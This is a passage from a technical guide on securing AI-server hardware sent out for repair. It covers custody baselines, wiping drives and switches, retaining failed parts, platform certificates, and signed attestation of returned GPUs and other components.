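1. Remove the machine from service. Staff move its jobs elsewhere and leave it connected only to an isolated maintenance network. Nobody else should then be able to change it between the final record and the handover.
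2. Capture the baseline, or refresh the one from acceptance. Staff explain every difference from the old record and save the new version beside it. If they can't explain a difference, the part should stay for investigation. Skipping this step could make an alteration that happened in the data center look like the depot's work.
3. Revoke certificates and credentials. The operator cancels every certificate, password and key that the machine could use to reach other systems, and changes any password it shared with other machines. Copies then stop working, and an attempt to use one is a sign that someone took it. Staff keep their own access to the machine until they have wiped it.
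4. Wipe storage and configuration. Besides protecting data, this gives the part a known starting state, so an unfamiliar account or setting on its return must date from the time away.
5. Release ownership, if the root of trust supports it and the unit is leaving for good. The operator's systems can then reject any device that still uses the old identity.
6. Seal and photograph the part. Numbered tamper-evident seals on the inner bag, photographed in place, can reveal whether someone opened it on the way to the workshop. They help only if the workshop checks them on arrival, because it has to break them to do the repair.
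7. Record the handover. The record names the people involved and gives the time, RMA number, tracking number, seal numbers and wipe results. It fixes the start of the custody break, so that staff can later spot an unexplained delay in transit.

Parts that hold no data don't need wiping, but their baseline should still be recorded before they leave. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, says in *Product Maintenance and Repairs* (2025) that government bodies should handle equipment under off-site repair according to the most sensitive information in the area it will return to, because a modified part could endanger the machines around it. By that rule, a power supply returning to a room where servers store model weights needs the same care as those servers.

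### What goes into the baseline

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for information technology equipment* (2026) require organizations to keep a register of their equipment, verify it regularly, and inspect each item after repair for unauthorized modifications. A register with only one serial number per server does not have enough detail for this inspection. A useful baseline lists each replaceable part and, where possible, the main chips on it.

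| Field | What to record | Still available if the part is dead? |
|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers | The number on each label and the one stored electronically, with the part number and slot | Labels yes; stored numbers sometimes |
| Device certificates | The full certificate chain for each root of trust, with a fingerprint of its public key | No |
| Firmware versions and hashes | For every chip that carries firmware, the version, the hash of the installed file and any signed measurement | Usually not |
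| Component list | Maker, model, serial number and position of each component, plus the platform certificate if there is one | Only what staff can see or test separately |
| Board revision | The revision printed on the board and the one stored electronically | Printed revision yes |
| Photographs | Both sides of the board at high resolution, with close-ups of connectors, labels and the area around the BMC | Yes |
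| Electrical measurements | Power draw at startup and idle, or resistance between the power input and ground, with the instrument and conditions | Resistance only, and the fault may have changed it |

Some of these fields are much stronger evidence than others. Anyone can reprint a label, and altered firmware can report the old version number. A hash, the short fingerprint of a file, changes if even one bit of the file does, but a hash that the suspect firmware computes of itself is weak evidence, so the baseline should record the source of each hash. The certificate is the strongest identity field, because when the part returns, the operator can test whether the chip still holds the matching private key.

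A platform certificate is a signed list of the components in a particular machine as its maker shipped it. It saves staff from compiling the list themselves, but after the first repair it is out of date unless someone issues a delta certificate recording the change.

Opening a machine to photograph its parts can conflict with the support contract. NVIDIA has a rule against removing a DGX case, so an operator that wants pictures of the inner boards should get NVIDIA's written agreement or take them while an authorized technician has the machine open. Heat sinks also cover much of a GPU module, and removing one just for a photograph could damage the part.

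Electrical measurements are optional for most operators. Temperature, firmware and ordinary variation between boards all change a server's power draw, and a small implant may use less power than the measurement error. The measurements are most useful on a simple part such as a power supply or cable, where staff can repeat the test with the same instrument.

The baseline should be signed, dated and stored away from the machine, in a system that repair staff can read but not edit. Otherwise, an insider who alters a part could alter its record too.

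### Parts that no longer power on

A server that won't start may still have a working BMC, because the BMC runs on standby power. If it does, staff can often read the component list, serial numbers and some firmware versions from the BMC. They can also move drives, memory modules and network cards to an isolated test machine and examine them there. If only one GPU module has failed, they can still record the rest of the server.

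Staff can record much less from a completely dead board. They can photograph it, copy its labels and board revision, and perhaps read a small identity chip with a bench tool. They can sometimes read the firmware from its storage chip with an external programmer, but this may mean opening the case, and NVIDIA's support does not cover damage from servicing by anyone other than its own representatives. The board cannot prove its identity, sign a report on its firmware, accept a wipe command or release its ownership.

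The best time to record the electronic fields is therefore at acceptance, when every part works and staff are already testing it. A script can collect most of them in minutes, then run again after each planned firmware update to keep the record current. Photographs take more labor, but they can wait because a dead board looks much the same as a working one. A large operator could photograph one board of each revision at delivery as a reference, and photograph individual units only when they are about to leave. This would save a great deal of work, but it would miss any change someone made to an individual board before it was photographed.

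### Where data and secrets remain

Drives are the obvious place to look for stored data, and AI servers have many. A DGX B200 has two 1.9-terabyte boot drives and eight 3.84-terabyte data drives, according to NVIDIA (2025), or about 34.5 terabytes in all. A GB200 compute tray can hold nine drives, and NVIDIA also lists two BlueField-3 network cards in it. Each card runs its own operating system, so it needs wiping too.

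| Location | What may remain there | What to do before it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Server boot and data drives | Training data, saved copies of the model, logs, passwords | Remove the drives, or purge them |
| BMC storage | Accounts, certificates, network settings, event logs | Follow the vendor's wipe procedure, then reinstall the firmware |
| Motherboard firmware storage | Startup settings, passwords, keys that control which software may start | Restore defaults and remove the operator's own keys |
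| Trusted platform module, a chip that stores keys | Keys that unlock drives or identify the server | Clear it and revoke the keys |
| Network card | Settings, and on some cards a full operating system with logs and keys | Reset it and reinstall its software |
| GPU module | Firmware, identity keys and error records; model weights only while powered | Disconnect power and ask the vendor what persists |
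| Server main memory | Data and keys in use, for a short time after shutdown | Disconnect power for several minutes |
| Switch control computer | Configuration, passwords, certificates, logs, addresses of other machines | Follow the Australian order of preference below |
| Switch forwarding chip | Address tables, while powered | Disconnect power |
| Optical transceiver | Identity data, sometimes a small writable area | Usually nothing |

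The table is general, and products differ. The best source for a particular model is the vendor's *statement of volatility*, which lists the components that hold data and shows whether each one keeps it without power. Operators should ask for one before buying, when the vendor has more reason to provide it.

### Wiping drives and switches

The July 2025 draft of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) sets out three levels of wiping. *Clearing* a drive overwrites or resets everything a user can normally reach, which stops simple attempts at recovery. *Purging* it makes recovery infeasible even for an advanced laboratory, while leaving the drive potentially usable. *Destroying* it gives the same protection but makes the drive unusable. The version that NIST, the US standards agency, finalized that September leaves the techniques to other documents, chiefly the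 engineering standard IEEE 2883 (NIST, 2025).

Clearing, which means overwriting the storage visible to the user, is a poor choice for the solid-state drives in AI servers. A drive may contain 1,024 gigabytes but make only 900 visible, and it moves data around to spread the wear, so overwriting the visible part can leave old data in the rest. A purge uses the drive's own sanitize command, which can reach all of the storage, but the operator has to trust that the manufacturer implemented the command correctly.

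The fastest kind of purge is *cryptographic erase*. The drive encrypts everything it stores, and erasing the key makes the data unreadable in a fraction of a second. Every copy of the key must be erased, including backups. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against relying on this method if sensitive data may have reached the drive before encryption was on, so drive encryption, like the baseline, needs to be in place from the start.

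Encryption can also make the data on a failed drive unreadable when the drive no longer accepts commands. Some systems lock the drive's internal key with a second key on the operator's own key server, and the data becomes unreadable if the operator destroys every copy of that second key. Without such an arrangement, physical destruction may be the only option.

How strictly to wipe a part depends partly on who will hold it. Under the draft, a part that leaves in a warranty exchange and will not return is outside the organization's control. A part at a repair company is still under its control if the contract specifically protects the confidentiality of the data. This distinction concerns secrecy, and a confidentiality clause doesn't stop a workshop employee from altering a board. Depot repair is therefore a custody break even under such a contract, and the operator still needs the baseline.

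Under the Australian Signals Directorate's rule ISM-1223, staff wipe switches and other network devices by following the device-specific guidance in the product's security evaluation documents. If there is none, they follow the vendor's wiping instructions. If neither exists, they load a dummy configuration file, perform a factory reset and then reinstall the firmware.

That last method is a reasonable fallback, but it works only if the reset clears everything that matters, which IBM's cleaning process failed to do in the Cloudborne experiment. Revoking credentials before the reset limits the harm from an incomplete wipe. The Australian rules also say that equipment should be destroyed if its storage can be neither removed nor wiped.

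### Releasing ownership

Some root-of-trust chips let a customer become the chip's *owner*, the party that may sign the code it runs. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* describes the process for an open-source design. To release a device, the operator's server reads its identifier and a random number that the chip generated when the operator took ownership. A key service signs an unlock command containing both values. The device can then erase the owner's secrets and restart, and its startup code checks the signature before changing the state to unlocked.

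From then on, the chip's attestation reports show it as unlocked and no longer include an owner. The operator can also remove the device from its list of trusted machines. When a new owner takes over, the chip generates a new secret and derives a new owner identity from it, so it could not return under its old owner identity.

Releasing ownership makes sense for a unit that is leaving for good. OpenTitan's maker can approve a new owner but cannot unlock a chip that still belongs to the old one, so a refurbisher may be unable to reuse a board that arrives locked. If a unit is due back from a depot, the operator may do better to erase its secrets but keep ownership, because the chip will then run only owner code that the operator has signed. However, the depot may then be unable to run its own diagnostic software on the chip, so it and the operator should agree on how to handle this before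 the unit ships.

If only the vendor controls a part's root of trust, the customer has no control over it to release. A dead chip cannot process the unlock command, but the operator can still stop trusting its identity.

### Keeping the failed part

A part the customer keeps cannot expose its data or keys at a depot. NVIDIA sells two media retention services that let customers keep failed parts after an exchange. One covers only the solid-state drives in DGX systems. NVIDIA's *Media Retention Services* (2023) describes the other, comprehensive service as covering all components in a DGX system. NVIDIA now offers the comprehensive service for network switches too.

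Both DGX services require an active support contract, and each reseller may decide whether to offer them. Under NVIDIA's *Media Retention Service Programs Datasheet* (2018), which covered the older DGX-1, customers could buy the comprehensive service only with the machine or when renewing support. If a reseller still applies that rule, an operator has to decide before the first failure involving sensitive data.

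For NVIDIA GPUs in another company's servers, the operator needs that company's program. Dell (2025) sells a "Keep Your Components" service, and it charges customers without the service if they damage a storage device before returning it or don't return it at all. Dell says it wipes or disables returned devices but accepts no contractual duty to do so. HPE's *Data Privacy & Media Handling* prohibits customers from returning storage media that holds sensitive data. They must wipe it, encrypt it or keep it, and they pay extra to keep it if they have no retention plan. A dead, unencrypted drive with sensitive data on it can't be wiped, so the customer has to keep it.

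An operator that keeps an NVIDIA part without a plan or a written waiver loses the free exchange and pays list price. Staff should confirm that the plan or waiver covers the part before they destroy it.

A kept part still needs secure storage until someone destroys it. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against shredding or pulverizing electronic storage unless it holds only the least sensitive data, because those methods can become ineffective as storage gets denser. Bending or cutting a device may leave readable pieces. The other methods they list are disintegration, melting and incineration. On a GPU module, only a few small chips are likely to hold data without power, so an operator with a good statement of volatility might destroy those chips and recycle the rest.

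Keeping parts also makes faults harder for the vendor to diagnose. NVIDIA uses returned data center GPUs to reproduce faults and look for their causes, which it can't do if the customer shreds the module. If a whole batch has the same defect, the operator may wait longer for a fix. Diagnostic logs can provide some of the missing information. An operator that keeps the part can examine it for tampering, but the replacement still comes from outside and needs the same checks as any other.

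### What it costs to keep a GPU module

Suppose a GPU module with a list price of $35,000 fails in a DGX H200 server (the price is an assumption, because NVIDIA doesn't publish one). Returning the module costs little beyond staff time, since NVIDIA pays for shipping in an advance exchange if the customer uses its approved carrier. Keeping it without a retention plan costs $35,000, plus a small amount for destruction.

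The alternative is to insure against such failures. Compsource's *Dgx H200 8x 141gb Ext* (2025), a US retailer's product page, gave a price of $103,453 for comprehensive retention on one server in April 2026. The page states no term, but the part number contains "60", and NVIDIA's 2018 part numbers used 12 and 36 for one and three years, so the example assumes five years. With eight GPUs per server, the plan pays for itself on GPU modules alone if the annual replacement rate *r* satisfies

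8 × 5 × *r* × $35,000 > $103,453

or *r* > 7.4 percent. The rates for the Delta supercomputer were far lower. The answer changes if NVIDIA exchanges the whole eight-GPU baseboard for one bad GPU, which it may do at its discretion. If a baseboard costs eight times as much as a module, the threshold falls to 0.92 percent.

| Annual replacement rate per GPU | Expected replacements per server in five years | Cost of keeping modules | Cost of keeping whole baseboards |
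|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 percent (Delta, A100) | 0.14 | $5,000 | $40,000 |
| 0.82 percent (Delta, H100) | 0.33 | $11,500 | $92,000 |
| 9 percent (ceiling from Llama 3 interruptions) | 3.6 | $126,000 | $1,008,000 |

The plan also covers motherboards, network cards and drives, so the comparison understates its value. A large operator would probably also negotiate a lower price. Even so, the operator should find out which unit NVIDIA will exchange before buying the plan.

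Keeping failed drives is much easier to justify. Aztek Computers' *718-DG7074+P2INR31* (2025), another retail listing, priced drive-only retention for the same type of server at $4,938, again without stating the term. Covering 12,500 servers, enough for 100,000 GPUs, would cost about $62 million, compared with $1.3 billion for the comprehensive plan. Keeping every failed GPU module without a plan would cost about $144 million over five years at Delta's H100 rate.

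Most operators would do well to routinely keep failed drives but return GPU modules, because GPU memory loses the model weights once the power is off. Operators that expect a foreign state to study their returned hardware have more reason to keep modules too, especially dead ones that staff could not wipe.

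## Receiving a part and matching it to its records

When a repaired or replacement part arrives with its paperwork, staff have to decide whether it is the part they expect before they connect it to anything important. Government rules require a check at this point but leave the method to the operator.

### What official rules require

The most direct requirement is control ISM-1598 in the Australian Signals Directorate's security manual, last updated in June 2026. Staff must confirm that repaired equipment still has its approved configuration and check it for unauthorized modifications. The control applies at every classification level up to top secret. The manual also requires organizations to define approved configurations for their equipment, so staff can check the configuration against their own records. Checking for unauthorized modifications is harder because they could be almost anything.

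The US equivalent is SR-11(2) in NIST's catalog of security controls, SP 800-53, reproduced in *Component Authenticity* on the compliance reference site myctrl.tools. Organizations must maintain configuration control over parts awaiting repair and repaired parts awaiting return to service, so any change to those parts needs approval and a record. NIST lets each organization choose which parts to include. FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for US government use, sets the choice to "all", so a cloud company under this control can't exempt its power supplies or optical modules.

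Neither control explains how to find an implant. NIST's discussion of SR-11(2) is just the word "None", and ISM-1598 gives only the result the inspection should reach. An auditor might well accept a form on which a technician has ticked "inspected". SR-11(2) is still useful because it covers both failed parts waiting for the carrier and repaired parts waiting for a slot, and parts tend to sit on an open shelf at both times.

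### The quarantine area

Returned parts should go first to a quarantine area, which is a locked room or cage with its own network. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*, a practical guide from NIST (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022), recommends testing new machines on a quarantine network, or otherwise isolating them until they pass. The server's BMC often has a separate network port, which also needs to be on the quarantine network. Otherwise the BMC would reach the operator's management systems before anyone had checked it.

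Most checks in this section need no internet connection. Dell's checking tool works offline, and HPE stores the necessary certificates in the server. Intel's system requires a file from a web portal, which staff can download on another computer and carry over.

In the NIST project, engineers booted each server over the network from an operating system that the lab supplied, so software on the server's own drives could not affect the result. The server's firmware still could, because it runs first and supplies much of the information about which hardware is present.

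Staff have to install a loose GPU module or network card in a test server before they can read it. That server should never enter production, because a malicious card could alter the server's firmware. Staff should also treat the other equipment on the quarantine network as exposed, and keep no passwords there that work elsewhere.

### Matching the shipment, step by step

The cheapest checks come first, and the part doesn't need power until the third.

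1. Shipment and seals. Staff photograph the box before opening it, read the carrier's tracking history for unexplained stops, and compare the seal numbers with those the sender reported. After a repair, any seals on the box cover only the return trip.
2. RMA record. The RMA number and part number should match, and the record should show whether the operator is expecting its own unit or a replacement. For a repaired unit, staff also need a report that lists every component the workshop changed. If it is missing, they should get it before continuing, because the fourth step depends on it.
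3. Serial numbers. Staff compare the number on the label, the number stored electronically, the vendor's record and, for the operator's own unit, the baseline. They also search the inventory for the same number on another machine, which would indicate a clerical error or a copy. The asset database in the NIST project enforced this by refusing to reuse an identifier.
4. Component list. With the machine running in quarantine, software reads the components, and staff compare the result with the baseline. Every difference should correspond to a line in the repair report.

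A replacement part has no baseline, so the operator should ask the vendor to send the part's serial number separately before shipping it. If the serial number is recorded only on a slip inside the box, anyone who swapped the part could have swapped the slip too. For the same reason, staff who find a mismatch should call the vendor on the phone number in the support contract, not the one on the delivery note.

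Most mismatches will have an ordinary explanation, such as a typing error or a workshop fitting a newer revision of a board. Staff should still find out the cause and record it before moving on, because the next person to examine the machine will see the same mismatch.

### Why labels and seals are weak evidence

A criminal case about smuggled AI servers shows how easily labels can be moved. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with diverting about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. The servers came from a US manufacturer, widely believed to be Supermicro, which is not a defendant.

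*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, summarizes an indictment that alleges the group set out thousands of "dummy" servers, or non-working replicas, where the company was supposedly storing its purchases. The first inspection was an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025. Before a later inspection by the US Commerce Department, two men allegedly unboxed some of the same dummies and used a hair dryer to transfer labels and serial number stickers to the dummies and their boxes. They then repacked the dummies in the manufacturer's packaging, and surveillance cameras recorded the work.

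One of the two men, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The same article dates the staging for the Commerce Department to December 2025. The other defendants have not been convicted. Supermicro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and the third man has not appeared in court, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026).

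The case involves no repairs, and a non-working replica would fail the first time an operator switched it on, but the stickers are relevant. If a workshop moved the label from a good network card to a worn or altered one of the same model, an inspector who only read labels would pass the second card.

Electronic serial numbers are only slightly better than stickers. The field is writable by design, because technicians who replace a server's system board often have to write the server's old serial number into the new board so that the warranty records still match.

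A broken seal, or one with the wrong number, is a good reason to stop. The other checks are still worth doing when the seal is intact, because someone inside the workshop could alter a part and then seal the bag as usual. For the most sensitive equipment, the Australian manual requires organizations to get the directorate's approval before they put labels on the outside, partly so that users can notice changes to the seals. An ordinary operator can apply the same idea by keeping its own asset tags away from seals and seams.

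### How a platform certificate works

A platform certificate is harder to move than a label because it identifies a key inside a chip, often the server's trusted platform module (TPM). The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes standards for such chips, published version 2.1 of the certificate format in January 2026. For a server with a TPM, the process is as follows.

1. At the factory, the manufacturer reads the certificate for the TPM's permanent key. It also lists the machine's components, with details such as maker, model and serial number.
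2. The manufacturer signs a record that combines the two. The record identifies one particular TPM, so it is no use in another machine.
3. The operator gets the platform certificate from the server's storage or the manufacturer's website. It gets the manufacturer's root certificate, which anchors the signature, by a separate route.
4. Software checks the signature against that root. If anyone has edited the list, the check fails here.
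5. The software challenges the TPM to prove that it holds the private key. A certificate copied from another machine fails at this point.
6. The software reads the components in the machine and compares them with the list.

The last step is the weakest because most components only report a name and number, and a substitute could be set up to report the expected ones. A chip that reports nothing will not show up.

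After a legitimate repair, such as replacing a memory module, the sixth step will fail until someone issues a delta certificate. First, the operator should run the check against the old record and confirm that the new module is the only difference. The issuer then signs a short certificate that refers to the original, removes the old module from the list and adds the new one. In later checks, the software starts with the original list, applies each delta in order and compares the machine with the result. If someone puts the old module back, the check fails.

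Any organization can issue a platform or delta certificate, and the operator's policy determines which issuers its software trusts. If the software accepted every well-formed delta certificate, an attacker could swap a part and then supply a certificate that made the swap look authorized.

The format can describe GPUs and network cards, the parts that matter most in an AI cluster, because version 2.1 supports a set of component codes for PCIe devices. The older Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Platform Certificate Profile* (2020), which introduced delta certificates, also allows a component's entry to refer to that component's own certificate. An eight-GPU baseboard could therefore have its own signed parts list, linked from the server's. But manufacturers choose whether to include this information, so an operator should check which parts a sample certificate lists before relying on it.

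Version differences also cause problems. The NSA publishes free software for creating these certificates, and its notes, *Which Spec Version?*, advise choosing a version that the checking software can read, because some version 2 data has no exact equivalent in older formats. An operator with several generations of servers should try a delta certificate on one machine of each type before it has to rely on one.

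### What NIST tested

Diamond and colleagues built a working system around such certificates. They used laptops from several makers and three servers: a Dell PowerEdge R650, an HPE ProLiant DL360 and a machine with an Intel server board, connected to three Seagate hard drives. The servers went through acceptance checks with their makers' tools. The tests of whether the system detects a change were more limited.

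| Test | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Give the checking tool another system's component file | Intel's certificate system | The check failed, as intended |
| Give it the wrong platform certificate | Intel's certificate system | The check failed, as intended |
| Change the hardware of a virtual machine | A simulated computer | The monitoring software detected the change |
| Remove the cover | HP laptop | The laptop locked until an administrator released it |
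| Update the firmware | Laptops from all the participating makers | A scanner recorded the change |

The first three tests simulated a component swap. They show that the software detects a mismatch between the list and the machine, but not that a real swap would produce one. An attacker would try to fit a part that reports the same model and serial number as the one it replaced. The guide includes no test of a physical component swap in a server, and it states that the work was not a red-team exercise, in which testers act as determined attackers.

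Intel's tool scanned hardware including processors, memory modules, drives, power supplies and network devices, but the guide doesn't list GPUs. For an AI server, the results therefore apply to the host computer but not to the GPUs, which hold the model.

The Seagate drives were the only separate components that did more than report a number. Each drive could sign a fresh challenge with its own key and then sign a report on its firmware, which is much harder to imitate than a number. Comparing the servers' own firmware with signed reference values from the manufacturer was left for future work. Some of the software was experimental, including the NSA program that checked the Dell and HP laptops, a prototype that the agency does not intend for production use.

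### A replaced system board

For example, an eight-GPU server goes back to its integrator with a dead system board and returns three weeks later. The chassis label is right, and all eight GPUs have the serial numbers in the baseline. But the TPM's key is different, so the checking software raises an alarm.

On many servers the TPM is fixed to the system board or locked to it, so replacing the board also changes the key, and an honest repair should trigger the alarm. An attacker who fitted a board prepared in advance would trigger the same alarm, as would a workshop that used a board from another customer's server without saying so. In each case the TPM may be genuine, with a valid certificate from its maker, but it doesn't match the one on record.

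The exact message may give a clue. Dell's tool first checks the certificate's signature and the key in the BMC. If either is wrong, it reports "Fail" without comparing components. If both are right but a component has changed, it reports a mismatch and logs what it expected and what it found. A new board with no valid certificate would produce a "Fail". A used board that still held its previous server's certificate could pass the key check and then produce a long list of mismatches. The expected values in that list would describe the previous server, so the operator would at least learn where the board had been.

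Otherwise, staff need information from outside the machine. The integrator should know which board it installed. Before shipping, it can read the new board's serial number and a fingerprint of the TPM's public key, then send them to the operator separately from the server. Staff can compare these with what arrives. A match shows that nobody swapped the board in transit, but it doesn't rule out tampering at the integrator's workshop, which supplied both the board and the fingerprint.

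If the integrator didn't record the fingerprint, the vendor may be able to confirm that it issued a board with that serial number for this RMA. This is weaker evidence, so the server should stay in quarantine while staff look for more.

Getting the fingerprint in advance also reduces false alarms. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs might have about 250 server crashes a month at IBM's rate. If one in five led to a new system board, staff would see this alarm 50 times a month, nearly always for an innocent reason, and would learn to click "accept". If they enter the expected key before the server arrives, a legitimate repair raises no alarm, and an alarm means that something differs from what the integrator reported.

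### Who signs the new record

Once staff have explained the change, someone has to sign it. A delta certificate works well for a memory module or a network card, but it is a poor fit for a new system board because the original certificate names a TPM that is no longer in the machine. Software that checks for the old key will reject the original certificate before it reads any delta. A new full certificate may be better, with a note in the operator's records linking it to the old one. In the first phase of the NIST project, the engineers regenerated the whole certificate after a change; they adopted delta certificates later. The choice of signer is the same for a delta or a full certificate.

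| Signer | What the signature proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The vendor accepted this component list for this machine | Whether the person who collected the list was honest |
| Depot or integrator | The workshop vouched for this list before shipping, so a later swap of a listed part may show up | Anything a workshop employee did or concealed |
| Operator | The operator found these parts when it checked the machine | Everything that happened before the check |

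None of these signatures covers an unlisted component or a hidden change inside a listed one. A depot's signature is the most useful for detecting tampering during return shipping, but also the easiest for a corrupt depot employee to misuse. The operator could accept it only for a machine with an open RMA, and only for the parts in the repair report. After its own checks, the operator can sign a final record, which becomes the reference for the next repair. Someone other than the person who did the repair should sign it, and the signing key should be kept away from the quarantine network.

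According to Diamond and colleagues, the manufacturer issues a machine's original certificate, and the owner generally issues its delta certificates. Dell's technicians instead use a special tool to generate a new component list in the field and send it to Dell, where the authority that signed the factory certificate also signs the new one. This conveniently keeps both certificates under one root certificate and stops a technician from issuing a certificate alone. But Dell is signing a list it received from the field, so its signature for a repaired server is weaker evidence than its signature for a server it has just built.

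In Intel's process, the customer uploads the machine's new configuration to Intel's portal and gets back a new set of signed files. The NIST team did this successfully with laptops. Intel's signature depends on the customer's own scan, so a customer that scans an altered machine will get a properly signed record of it.

The guide describes the certificates that HPE installs at the factory but gives no procedure for updating them after a repair. An operator buying HPE servers should ask who will issue the new certificate when a system board fails, and whether HPE's checking tool will accept one that the operator has signed.

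## Checking identity, debug state and firmware by signed reports

Labels and stored serial numbers are easy to copy, so staff next request an attestation, which is a signed report, from every chip that has a root of trust. A good report shows whether the chip is the same one that left, whether its debugging access is closed, and which firmware it started.

### One exchange with a returned GPU

Suppose a GPU module has come back from a depot under its old serial number, and staff have installed it in a test server in the quarantine area. The operator's checking software, the *verifier*, runs on a different machine that the operator trusts. The messages follow SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), which the industry body DMTF maintains. SPDM became an international standard in February 2026 with ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026).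 The exchange has five steps.

1. Fresh challenge. The verifier picks a random number, the *nonce*, and sends it to the GPU. The GPU's signature has to cover the nonce, so nobody can pass off a report that the GPU signed before it left.
2. Certificate chain. The GPU sends the certificate for its public key, along with the certificates that link it to NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier checks each signature in the chain and asks NVIDIA's server whether any of the certificates has been revoked.
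3. Signed measurements. A measurement is usually a fingerprint of a piece of firmware or of a setting. The GPU sends its measurements and signs them together with the nonce. A substitute with copied certificates would fail here.
4. Comparison with reference values. NVIDIA publishes signed files that list the measurements it expects for each version of the GPU's startup firmware and driver. The verifier compares the GPU's measurements with these.
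5. Decision. The operator admits the GPU, repairs it, isolates it or disables it.

Those four outcomes come from the Open Compute Project's *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (2023), a design that engineers from Google, Microsoft, IBM, Intel and other companies contributed to. One option, particularly useful after a repair, is for the server to hold a card's main data connection in reset while it checks the card over a separate connection, so a card that fails the check never exchanges data over the main one. The design recommends that devices be ready to report what they support within 15 seconds of getting power.

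Under DMTF's *SPDM Specification*, a device signs its measurements only if the verifier requests a signature, so an operator that writes its own checking software can end up with an unsigned list, which proves very little. Some devices can't sign their measurements at all. Some also can't take new measurements on request and return those from their last start instead, so staff have to reset them first. Restarting every returned part before requesting its measurements avoids this problem.

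On NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, the request goes through the host server's driver to a processor on the GPU, which supplies the signed measurements, according to a user's post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*. A compromised test server could therefore block the report but could not change it without invalidating the signature. If the server also verified the report, however, it could report a false result. NVIDIA's attestation kit can export the evidence, so staff can carry it to a machine outside quarantine and verify it there. That machine needs a connection to NVIDIA to get current revocation status.

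### Why a pass doesn't identify the GPU

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results the kit returns, including an overall pass or fail, whether the nonce matched, the status of each certificate chain, whether the measurements matched the reference values, and whether secure boot and debugging are on.

An overall pass means that a genuine NVIDIA GPU is running firmware and a driver that NVIDIA recognizes, but not that it is the GPU the operator sent away. A used GPU from another customer's data center would also pass. To find out whether the same chip has returned, staff have to compare its certificate and public key with the baseline themselves, because NVIDIA's software has no access to the baseline.

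The Open Compute Project also lists a looser policy, under which the operator accepts a device the first time it appears and later checks only that its measurements stay the same. This is a reasonable shortcut for new equipment from a trusted source, but it would be a mistake after a repair, because later checks would compare the device only with its state on return from the depot.

Repair can cause a measurement mismatch without any tampering. NVIDIA has warned that diagnostics run on Hopper GPUs before an RMA can permanently disable a faulty memory channel by blowing fuses in the chip. The GPU then works normally, but its measurements have changed, and drivers older than r550.127.05 don't recognize the change, so attestation fails. Staff who see this should update the driver on the test server and repeat the attestation. If the mismatch remains, the GPU should stay in quarantine.

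Operators should also try the procedure on a new machine of each type at acceptance, so that they find any gap in support before they have to check a returned module. NVIDIA's description of the GPU architecture check names only Ampere and Hopper, although the company has since released the Blackwell generation used in the B200 and GB200.

### Which parts can sign a report

An eight-GPU server needs eight GPU reports, plus separate reports for the NVLink switch chips, the network cards and any other component that can sign one. The table shows support as of 2026. Support varies by model, so the baseline should record which parts of a machine produced a valid report at acceptance.

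| Part | Can it sign a report? | What to know |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA data center GPU | Yes, on supported models | The report covers the startup firmware and driver |
| NVLink switch chip | Yes, on supported models | NVIDIA's attestation kit handles it alongside the GPUs |
| BlueField-3 network card | Yes | It has room for the customer's own certificates as well as NVIDIA's |
| Other network card | Depends on the model | Ask for the list of measurements, too |
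| CPU | Yes, on recent Intel and AMD server models | The report covers the processor's firmware and a protected virtual machine, not the board |
| Motherboard | Yes, if it has a TPM | The report covers the startup firmware and settings |
| BMC | Only with a root of trust | Often a separate chip on the board |
| Drive | Some models | The Seagate drives in NIST's project could do it |
| NVIDIA switch tray | Yes, for components with a root of trust | Staff request the reports through the tray's BMC |
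| Other network switch | Depends on the maker | The control computer is more likely to support it than the forwarding chip |
| Memory module, power supply, fan, optical module, cable | Usually not | Other checks have to cover these |

NVIDIA documents how a verifier can request signed measurements from its switch trays through Redfish, a standard web interface for managing hardware. The verifier supplies the nonce. The reference values for network devices come in a signed file format called CoRIM, according to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. The format was still a draft when NVIDIA adopted it, so it could change, and operators might then need to update their software.

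The newest version of the GPU results has an optional field that identifies the connections between a GPU and the NVLink switch chips. This field could help staff confirm that the switch chips that signed reports are the ones wired to the GPUs.

The last row of the table may shrink. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* is an open design for a root of trust that chipmakers can build into their own products. Version 1 was aimed at CPUs, GPUs, network cards and solid-state drives, and version 2 also covers BMCs, memory modules and power supplies. It is unclear whether the makers of such cheap parts will adopt it.

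Until then, the Open Compute Project advises listing every security-relevant device in the inventory, including those that can't attest. The inventory also helps detect when someone has replaced a network card that could sign reports with an older one that couldn't. Careless software would record the older card as "not supported" without flagging the change. Any part that signed a report before it left should have to sign one when it returns.

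### Lifecycle states in OpenTitan

Debugging access lets an engineer halt a chip's processor, read its memory and test its circuits. A workshop may need this to find out why a chip failed, but an attacker could use it to read secrets or change code. Many chips control debugging access through a *lifecycle state*, a setting stored in the chip's fuses that determines whether this access is open and which secrets the chip can use. Blown fuses can't be restored, so a chip can only move forward through its states.

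For example, OpenTitan, the open-source design whose ownership release was described earlier, keeps debugging closed in normal service, when the chip is in the PROD state. To open debugging for failure analysis, the chipmaker has to move the chip into a state named RMA. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* and *Theory of Operation* describe the process.

1. Someone gives the chip its RMA token, a 128-bit password that is different for every chip and that the chipmaker controls.
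2. The chip adds one to a permanent counter, and only then checks the token. Once the counter reaches 24, the chip rejects further attempts.
3. If the token is right, the hardware erases all the owner's code and data from the chip's flash memory and confirms that they are gone.
4. The chip fuses in the new state. After a restart, all debugging functions are open.

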